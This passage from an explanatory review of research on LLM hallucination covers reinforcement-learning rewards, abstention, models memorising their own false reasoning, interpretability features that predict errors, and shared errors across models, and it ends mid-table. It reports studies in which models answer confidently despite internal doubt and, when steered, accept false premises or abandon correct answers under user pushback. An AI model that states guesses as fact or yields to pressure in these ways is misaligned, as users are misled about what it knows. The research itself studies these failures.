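In a third study, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) did train their own models, but they tested instead whether models would still refuse mathematics problems that can't be solved. They made such problems by altering competition questions. In one original question, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has no unique solution. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

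The researchers trained four models on about 40,000 problems, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. They instructed the model in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, but in ordinary training all of the problems were meant to have answers, so that reply always scored 0. They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal scored the point.

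| Model | Unsolvable maths refused: ordinary | With 10% unanswerable | Unanswerable factual questions refused: ordinary | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 75% | 1% | 70% |

The three larger models recovered well, and their refusals carried over from mathematics to unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 5 points on four of the five tests, and by 3 to 10 points on the fifth, a competition with only 40 problems. However, all five tests of answerable questions were mathematical, so they do not rule out that a model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions also refuses many that it could have answered.

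These results don't contradict those of Yao and colleagues, because a reasoning model can recall more facts than its predecessor and still lose the ability to refuse a flawed problem.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested refusals more widely, with 20 models and over 35,000 questions without a definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, some concern events after the model's training, and some leave out a necessary detail. For example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. Any reply that pointed out the problem counted as an abstention.

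Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, and they often made up details missing from the question. When the researchers raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention rate stayed level or fell. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

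The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning before giving a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models can recognise an unsolvable problem internally and still fail to abstain. A prompt describing when to abstain made models abstain more often, so they keep some of this ability after the training.

One of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B, learned to reason by imitating the output of another model that had been trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore can't have directly caused R1-Distill to abstain less. However, Kirichenko and colleagues saw abstention fall at the RLVR step in the Tulu 3 series, after SFT and DPO had mostly raised it.

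### Learning from its own false statements

These studies mostly evaluate a model by its final answer. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) asked what happens to the false statements a model makes before reaching a correct answer.

In their training runs, the model attempts each question eight times and writes out its reasoning each time. A program checks the final answer and ignores the reasoning. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the others:

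advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the advantage is positive, training makes every token of the attempt more likely, including the reasoning. If a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself, and then answers correctly, the whole attempt is rewarded, so the sentence about Arizona becomes more likely too.

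To measure this, Atmakuru and Goyal took a false statement from a successful attempt and turned it into a multiple-choice question, with three other plausible options. Then they put the question to versions of the model saved during training:

memorisation score = average recall after the rewarded attempt − recall just before it

Recall is how often the model picks its own earlier falsehood. The comparison repeats this measurement with false statements from 1,000 questions never used for training.

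The experiments tested six models on two sets of questions. One set came from TriviaQA, and the other covered stories and articles that the models had studied in extra training and had to remember. The scores are in percentage points.

| Model | Stories: rewarded | Stories: comparison | Trivia: rewarded | Trivia: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.85 | 0.89 | 3.19 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.14 | 0.24 | 3.71 | −0.76 |
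| Qwen3-14B | 5.52 | 0.58 | 3.56 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 4.44 | 0.56 | 3.77 | −0.23 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 5.11 | −0.02 | 4.24 | 0.66 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (mixture of experts) | 6.88 | 0.55 | 5.58 | 0.14 |

Recall of the rewarded falsehoods rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 points for the other falsehoods. The two mixture-of-experts models also learned their own falsehoods. OLMoE had the highest scores in both sets, while the other one had the lowest score on the stories, so this design made no consistent difference. All six models are transformers, and nobody has yet run this test on recurrent or diffusion models.

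Taking a false statement back didn't help. On the trivia questions, the scores for retracted and unretracted falsehoods were within 0.18 points of each other in every model. Trying an idea and abandoning it is a good way to find a solution in mathematics, but on a question of fact it mostly gives the model practice at stating falsehoods.

The models also learned falsehoods more strongly when the questions were harder, which follows from how the advantage is calculated. With rewards of 1 and 0, a right answer has an advantage of 1 if half of the eight attempts succeed, but about 2.6 if it is the only success. Any false statements in that attempt are reinforced just as strongly. Another round of training didn't erase what the models had learned, and a penalty for diverging from the starting model lowered the scores by only half a point.

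### What the multiple-choice test leaves open

Atmakuru and Goyal warn that choosing a false option doesn't mean a model would generate it unprompted. Every option was false in most questions. They checked 200 of the trivia questions and found the true answer among the options in only 39. A model that has to choose among four false options may pick the one it has seen before without treating it as true.

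The results of their other checks are more worrying. On the 39 questions whose options included the truth, the models chose it 27 times before training and 15 times after, while they chose the falsehood 8 times before and 14 times after. When the researchers added "None of the above" to the options, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the rewarded attempt. The models also became much more likely to generate the false statement in response to the original question.

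The same training also made the models more accurate. After two passes, their accuracy had risen by about 9 points on the held-out story questions and about 3 points on the trivia. Some of the learned falsehoods presumably appear in the models' answers, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models make more false statements overall after training.

Another weakness is that the comparison statements came from questions outside the training data. The gap between 4.83 and 0.17 therefore reflects the whole effect of training on a question, not only the effect of the reward. False statements from failed attempts at the same question would make a stricter comparison.

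### Rewards for true reasoning

One remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. Li and Ng did this with a second model that compares each sentence of the reasoning with a source text. A sentence scores 1 if the text supports it, −1 if the text contradicts it, and 0 if it does neither. The algorithm adds the average score to the reward for the answer. If an attempt reaches the right answer through a false sentence, the algorithm also reverses the sign of the advantage for that sentence, so training makes it less likely.

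After this training, the base model Qwen2.5-7B improved from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA, and from 65.2% to 89.5% on school mathematics. Ordinary GRPO on the same data scored lower on HaluEval-QA, so the extra reward seems to have contributed. The method needs a source text for every factual question, which developers won't have for most of what users ask.

Li and Ng also offer a theory of why rewarding only the answer causes problems. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, every attempt gets zero reward, and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. This explains how a confident error can persist through reinforcement learning, but not why such errors would become more common.

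*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that checking all of a model's reasoning made its answers more faithful to a supplied document but less accurate on LongFact, where the model works from memory. The checker may have counted guesses that the model was about to reject as claims. Atmakuru and Goyal similarly warn that punishing every false statement could discourage the trial and error that makes reasoning useful. Wang and colleagues settled on checking a summary that the model writes at the end of its reasoning.

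The reward for short questions was 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0% of all questions, and its right answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. On TriviaQA, wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%, though the training data included other TriviaQA questions. Most of the drop in wrong answers came early in training, before accuracy had improved much, which suggests that learning to refuse is easier than learning facts.

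Long-form answers became more accurate partly because they became shorter. In Qwen3-4B's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, while the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.

### Rewards for honest confidence

A model can also be honest about a guess by saying how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to give a confidence, q, with each answer, and rewarded it like this:

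reward = c − (q − c)²

c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. If a model has a 30% chance of being right and gives a confidence of 100%, its average reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If it gives a confidence of 30%, the average is 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09.

More generally, a model with probability p of being right earns p² on average if it reports p as its confidence, so it does best by giving its most likely answer and stating the true probability. The first term is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect result by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong with a confidence of zero.

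| Measure | Base model | Ordinary reward | With Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, six other tests | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other tests | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The researchers trained the model on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions about supplied paragraphs. They sometimes removed the paragraphs containing the answer, so the model lacked the information to be sure of its answer. With the new reward, its calibration error on these questions fell almost to zero, with little loss of accuracy.

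The model trained with the ordinary reward seems to have stated near-100% confidence every time. Its published calibration errors, 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other tests, equal its shares of wrong answers, as they would if it had always stated 100%. Prompting it to analyse its uncertainty first lowered the HotpotQA error only to 0.34.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large. This reward also doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers, because the model answers every question. Users benefit only if the product displays the model's confidence or withholds answers whose confidence falls below some threshold.

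### What a guess is worth

Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and errors cost nothing, guessing earns 0.3 points on average:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

"I don't know" earns 0, so the model should guess. If an error costs 1 point, the average changes sign:

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4

Now the model should abstain. Benchmark scores create the same incentive, but here the reward directly changes the model's parameters.

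*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) best separates the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm, because it trains the same models with GRPO under two rewards. Both score a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as −1. The binary reward also scores "I don't know" as −1, while the ternary reward scores it as 0.

| Reward | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Guess at 30% confidence | Better choice |
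|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | Guess |
| TruthRL, binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.4 | Guess |
| TruthRL, ternary | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.4 | Abstain |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Guess |

Penalizing errors doesn't discourage guessing if abstaining receives the same penalty, as it does under the binary reward. Under Wang and colleagues' scheme, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the model is more than 10% sure of its answer. This fits their results. Qwen3-4B learned to decline most questions on SimpleQA, where it had been right less than 3% of the time, but still attempted most of those on TriviaQA.

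Wei and colleagues tested the models on four sets of questions. These are the averages when the models had no documents to consult, as shares of all questions.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, SFT on right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama, ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
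| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, SFT on right answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen, binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, ternary reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The last two rows for each model use the same algorithm and starting model, so the reward must account for the difference. The models also abstained selectively. With the ternary reward, Llama was right on 60% of the questions it attempted, compared with 37% under the binary reward.

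The reward is therefore the main reason that reinforcement learning makes models guess. SFT did even more harm here because it too gave the models only answers to learn from. Shi and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and also found that refusals disappeared when they weren't rewarded and mostly came back when they were.

The training method still matters. Wei and colleagues also tried SFT with "I don't know" as the target for questions a model had failed in all 256 attempts. Llama's wrong answers fell to 33.5% and its right answers to 19.9%, so reinforcement learning with the ternary reward did better on both measures. The effect that Atmakuru and Goyal found also depends on the method, because GRPO rewards a whole attempt based on its last line. A penalty for wrong answers wouldn't stop a model from learning the false statements in an attempt that ends correctly.

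Changing the reward also didn't give the models knowledge they lacked. Without documents, Llama answered about as many questions correctly after training with the ternary reward as before. With retrieved documents, its correct answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4% and its wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%.

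## What happens inside a model when it invents a fact

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline questions by default unless something in the question, such as a familiar name, switches that default off. If the name is familiar but the model lacks the facts, it may invent them. Researchers have also found signals in open models that distinguish known names from unknown ones. They can often predict from a model's internal activity that its answer will be wrong, but preventing the wrong answer has proved much harder.

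### How researchers find and test a feature

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A feature is a direction in these activations, meaning a weighted sum of the numbers that increases when the text involves something specific, such as a basketball player.

The individual numbers are hard to interpret because one number can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

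x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x stands for the activations, each d is a direction, each a is how active that direction is, and b is a constant. Training penalises using many directions at once, so most of the a's are zero for any given token. Researchers then label a direction based on which texts make it active.

The label is only a guess. To test it, they change the activations while the model is running, which they call steering:

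new x = x + αd

A positive α turns the feature up and a negative one turns it down. If turning up an "unknown name" feature makes the model decline a question it would normally answer, the feature can influence whether the model declines. That doesn't prove the model normally uses the feature this way, because a large enough α can have effects that never occur in ordinary use.

### The default to decline in Claude 3.5 Haiku

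In 2025 Anthropic studied ten behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku in this way. For one of them, the researchers tested the model on someone it didn't recognise, Michael Batkin. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it completed it with "pickleball". When they asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it couldn't find a sports figure by that name.

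The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default in every chat. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question was about Michael Jordan instead, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

To test this, they turned up the known-answer features in the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, such as chess, instead of declining to answer. When they turned the same features down in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty.

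The researchers also looked at an error the model made without steering. When they asked it for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the known-name features that Jordan's name activated. When the researchers weakened these features enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

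This fits Fan and colleagues' suggestion that models attempt questions about obscure real things because they half-recognise them.

The evidence comes from a few prompts in one model, and some of it doesn't fit the proposed mechanism. Increasing the activity of the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to make changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity, so they think they have found only part of the mechanism.

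### Known and unknown names in open models

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar features in Gemma 2. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on many known names and few unknown ones, or the reverse.

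The best features worked for all four categories. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the song "Yellow Submarine", and another was active on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

These features came from the base model, but they also affected the chat version. When Ferrando and colleagues turned up the unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even one about a well-known basketball player. Turning up the known-name feature could make it invent details about a nonexistent player, though on average this reduced refusals only slightly. The researchers suggest that post-training reused a distinction the model had learned in pretraining. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

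They also found one way the features might work. When the model answers a question about a film, certain attention heads (parts of an attention layer) attend to the film's name and retrieve information about the film. Turning up the unknown-name feature reduced this attention, even for known films.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering on Gemma 2 2B and again got a large effect, with the model declining 79% of questions about unknown names, up from 33%. But the change they added was about twice the size of the activations. They then changed the feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it to a high value that still occurs naturally raised the share of declined questions by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance, while a far higher value raised it by 12 points.

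In another test, researchers copied the feature's value from questions about unknown names into matching questions about known ones. This reproduced only 12% of the normal difference in how often the model declined to answer the two kinds of question, and that effect could be due to chance. Setting a separate refusal direction to a value it naturally takes raised refusals of instructions by 29 points, which shows that the method can detect real effects.

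So the feature is a fairly good sign that a name is unfamiliar, but on its own it seems to have little effect on whether Gemma declines. That doesn't contradict the account of Claude, because that account involves groups of features. Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the average difference between activations for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value reproduced 89% of the difference in declining, but removing it eliminated only 7%. Other parts of the model may carry the same information and compensate.

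### Neurons that predict wrong answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied individual neurons, the units in a model's feed-forward layers. They asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They trained a classifier to separate the two groups using as few neurons as possible, and called the neurons that predicted errors "H-Neurons".

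The researchers studied two models each from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. H-Neurons made up between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, that is about 35 out of 348,160.

| Model | New trivia questions | Same number of random neurons | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% |
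| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% |

The figures show how accurately the classifier identified hallucinated answers. It did better on trivia than a classifier using random neurons in every model, but for Llama 3.1 8B it did worse than chance on questions about invented things.

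Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activity by up to three. The models generally became more likely to accept false premises, adopt false claims from a supplied text, give up a correct answer when the user objected, and follow harmful instructions. The increase wasn't always steady. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, agreement with the user rose and then fell.

The researchers describe the common factor as over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the request even when the response is false or unsafe. None of these tests measures how often a model invents facts when answering ordinary questions, so the experiment is better evidence that the neurons affect compliance than that they cause hallucination.

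The classifiers also scored above chance on all six corresponding base models. In most of the models, post-training had changed these neurons less than others. The signal therefore seems to arise in pretraining, which is also where hallucination originates according to Kalai and colleagues' theory. However, a neuron that predicts errors in a base model doesn't necessarily cause them.

### Replications in 2026

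In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct answer. Their detectors used at most nine neurons each, and their AUROC ranged from 0.61 on general web questions to 0.97 on biomedical ones.

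The method seems to pick a few neurons from a much larger group that carries the same information, so the particular neurons matter less than their original name implies. Resampling the training questions often produced a different set of neurons, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three groups of questions. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 had a close counterpart outside the set whose activity rose and fell with theirs.

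Switching the neurons off lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues count this as evidence that the neurons help cause hallucination. But switching off neurons that cause hallucination should raise accuracy, unless it also makes the model decline questions it would have got right. Their scoring counts refusals as wrong answers, so it can't show whether that happened. The detector may also have partly learned to recognise refusals.

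*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) reports a more negative result for five models. The detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on the subject they were trained on, but only 0.56 on other subjects. The paper concludes that hallucination has no universal neural signature.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the tasks differed as well as the subjects. One task was judging the sentiment of financial news and another was finding security flaws in code, and a wrong answer to either isn't really an invented fact. Cavus and colleagues' detector transferred well when the training and test questions both asked for facts from memory. After training on trivia, it scored 0.87 on biomedical questions.

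### How widely models share the mechanism

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a feature in a larger and newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, that separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81. There is much less evidence for the full mechanism than for its parts.

| Evidence | Models |
|---|---|
| Default tendency to decline, suppressed by known names | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
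| Features for known or unknown names | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.6 |
| Neurons that predict errors | Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, Mistral, Nemotron, Phi-3.5, Qwen2.5 |

None of the open models in the table is purely recurrent or a diffusion model. When Huang and colleagues compared the architectures in 2024, they noted that almost all research on detecting hallucinations had dealt with transformers.

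Researchers have since built hallucination detectors for diffusion models. *DynHD* (2026) tracks how uncertain Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B are about each token as they fill in an answer, and looks for departures from the normal pattern. *TRE* (2026) explains that methods for left-to-right models may not work on diffusion models, because a diffusion model updates many positions at once. DynHD's results show that errors leave a trace in these models, but they don't show that a familiar name suppresses a tendency to decline to answer. Dream would be a good model to test for this, since it started from Qwen2.5's weights and might have kept some of its features.

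### Why detecting an error doesn't prevent it

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found that, from the fifth layer of Gemma 2 2B onwards, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish questions about real things from questions about invented ones. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

Pushing the activations along the direction that separated the two groups made the model refuse less often. Multiplying a feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 did not change how often it refused. A direction based on cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", worked better and reduced the share of invented answers to about 40%.

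The direction that indicates an invented name was almost at right angles to the one that makes the model refuse, so changing the first does little to the second. Galeone and colleagues got their best results by mixing the two. With this mixture, the model declined 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of those with more plausible ones, and wrongly declined only one of 55 questions about real things.

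Interventions can also make hallucination worse. In Qwen3.6-27B, steering a single feature did not change how well refusals matched the model's knowledge. When Vicentino switched off 200 features, wrong answers about known names rose from 62% to 77% and right ones fell from 8% to zero. However, this was a poor setting to look for an improvement, because the model gave so few right answers to begin with.

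The effect of steering also depends on whether the model has the fact. *HACK* (2025) found that steering reduced errors only on questions for which the model had the knowledge. *MoRFI* (2026) studied models that had lost known facts through fine-tuning on new ones. A version fine-tuned only on known facts could still recall 72–87% of the facts that steering recovered. Those facts were apparently still in the model's parameters but had become harder to retrieve.

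In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues try to train a model to have the benefit of steering without anyone monitoring and adjusting its activations during use.

A developer could also use a detector to trigger a web search or a warning, without changing the activations. The main problem would be false alarms. If 10 out of 100 answers are wrong, a detector that catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 20% of right ones will flag 8 wrong answers and 18 right ones, so more than two-thirds of its warnings will be false. Gao and colleagues tested their classifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which hides this problem.

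### Familiarity, difficulty or truth

A detector that separates famous names from invented ones may only be responding to how common the names are. Galeone and colleagues could tell the two apart 83% of the time using the size of the numbers that represent a name before the model's first layer processes it. At that point, the model can't have tried to recall anything about the person or place.

The internal signal also separates obscure real things from well-known ones. Some researchers argue that this shows the signal reflects knowledge, but a signal that tracked only familiarity would separate them too.

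Che and Li separated familiarity from knowledge by asking about the same thing under two names, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation, BFP4F. The common name raised the known-name feature, and the model's accuracy was 11 percentage points higher than with the rare name. Copying all the activations from the common name into the question with the rare name recovered almost all of that gain, but copying only the feature's value recovered none of it. The feature rises with a familiar name but doesn't supply what the model needs to answer.

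A familiarity detector would probably miss errors about famous subjects, such as the tuned Mistral-7B's claim that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a different signal by comparing right and wrong answers, excluding refusals. One feature in an earlier Gemma model predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

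Some detectors do much better than this. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports scores of 0.90 to 1.00 for Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, using one layer from the middle or later part of each. Such high scores call for some caution, because the true and false answers in a benchmark can differ in wording as well as in truth.

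Question difficulty is another possible explanation. Gao and colleagues compared questions a model always got right with questions it always got wrong, so a neuron that responds to hard questions would look like a hallucination neuron. A stricter test would compare right and wrong answers to the same question, which keeps both the name and difficulty fixed.

In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) asked ten base models each question 150 times and found many questions that the same model answered both correctly and incorrectly. They analysed the text of the answers, not the models' activations, but researchers could use the same questions to test whether a detector that reads activations still works when only the truth of the answer changes.

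## Whether different models invent the same things

Language models tend to invent things in response to the same kinds of request, but most of their inventions differ from one model to another. When five models wrote code for the same 40,000 or so prompts in April 2026, only about 5% of the nonexistent software packages they named came from all five. But those packages accounted for 42% of all mentions of nonexistent packages. On multiple-choice tests, where the wrong answers are already written, models pick the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance.

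### The same habit or the same answer

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) shows how much models share a tendency to invent things. Some of its prompts asked for code using nonexistent software packages. Together, the models went along with 94% of the prompts that named a nonexistent JavaScript package, but only 14% of those that misspelled a real package. The request was more than twice as good a predictor of hallucination as the choice of model. But the prompts supplied the fake names, so the experiment can't show whether two models would invent the same one on their own. The chatbots that invented expansions of PGGB came up with three different ones.

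For multiple-choice questions, researchers measure shared mistakes by counting how often two models pick the same wrong option when both are wrong. A question with k options has k − 1 wrong ones, so two models choosing among those at random would agree this often:

chance agreement = 1 / (k − 1)

That is 33% for four options and 11% for ten.

This baseline is too low when one wrong option is especially tempting. Suppose 80% of the wrong answers to a ten-option question go to one option, and the other eight wrong options share the rest equally. Two unrelated models would agree nearly 65% of the time when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by estimating expected agreement from how often other models' wrong answers match on the same question.

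When there is no list of options, researchers can compare the sets of names that two models invent:

Jaccard overlap = names in both sets ÷ names in either set

If one model invents four names, another invents five, and two names are in both sets, there are seven different names and the overlap is 2/7, or 0.29. This measure ignores frequency, so a name that a model uses once counts as much as one it uses a hundred times.

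### Agreeing on the wrong option

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of over 350 models. (A different Kim audited definitions of hallucination.) Most of the data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
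|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

When both models in a pair answered a question wrong, every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM chose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict. On Hugging Face, this agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture, after adjusting for other differences. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the HELM questions they both missed, probably because Meta had based one on the other. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

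More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes. In the paper's regression, if two models are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, their agreement is about 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13 points higher on HELM. Good models may be converging on the same false beliefs, or, as Kim and colleagues point out, they may prefer wrong answers that are closer to the truth. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise agreement, because two models that both gave the right answer would count as making the same error.

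Several papers from 2026 also found shared errors:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.
- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident errors on hard science questions. It used only 46 questions, and four models all failed six of them. The paper suggests flawed questions as one possible cause.
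- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Choosing models from different developers may not do much to prevent shared errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured whether 15 models from nine developers failed on the same questions. On a mix of general tests, the average correlation between models' failures was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Two models counted as failing together even if they gave different wrong answers.

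None of this shows that different models invent the same things. A model that picks a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test hasn't invented it, because the test's writers supplied that answer and tried to make it attractive.

### Questions about things that don't exist

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing inventions by having models write the questions too. They prompted 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families to make up a concept in a subject such as physics or religion, write a four-option question about it, and name the "correct" answer. GPT-4o, for example, wrote a question about which event in the sky would signal the return of a sage in the "Zorban faith". Other models then tried to answer the questions, with the options shuffled.

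No answer is correct, so a model guessing at random should match the question writer's choice 25% of the time. The models matched it on 54% of the questions they answered. When the question writer first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about the concept, they matched it 86% of the time, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph.

Clues in the questions are part of the explanation. After writing a paragraph, most of the models that wrote the questions made the "correct" option the longest more than half the time. Always choosing the longest option would still have scored below 86%. Three researchers who tried 340 of the questions did much worse than the models.

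The models evidently tend to favor the same made-up answers. But the second model only had to choose among options written by the first, so this doesn't show that two models would independently invent the Zorban faith. The models were also told to make something up, so their questions weren't hallucinations in the usual sense until another model treated them as real, which happened often. Even Claude 3 Opus, the most cautious model on questions based on a paragraph, answered 87% of them.

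### Invented software packages

Code provides a better test because models generate the names themselves. Programmers install packages of code by name from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model recommends a package that isn't in the registry, it has probably invented the name, and researchers can check whether other models invent the same one.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of this kind. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code, which led to 2.23 million package recommendations, 19.7% of them for packages that didn't exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The models invented 205,474 different names, and 81% of the names the researchers compared came from only one model, even though several models were from the same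 family.

However, a model often repeated its own inventions. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced fake names and ran each one ten more times. In these reruns, 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never did. Asking the same model again would therefore fail to expose many inventions that a different model might not repeat.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models. Churilov first published the study in May and revised its figures in November after checking the names against the live registries.

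| Model | Nonexistent, of all packages mentioned |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
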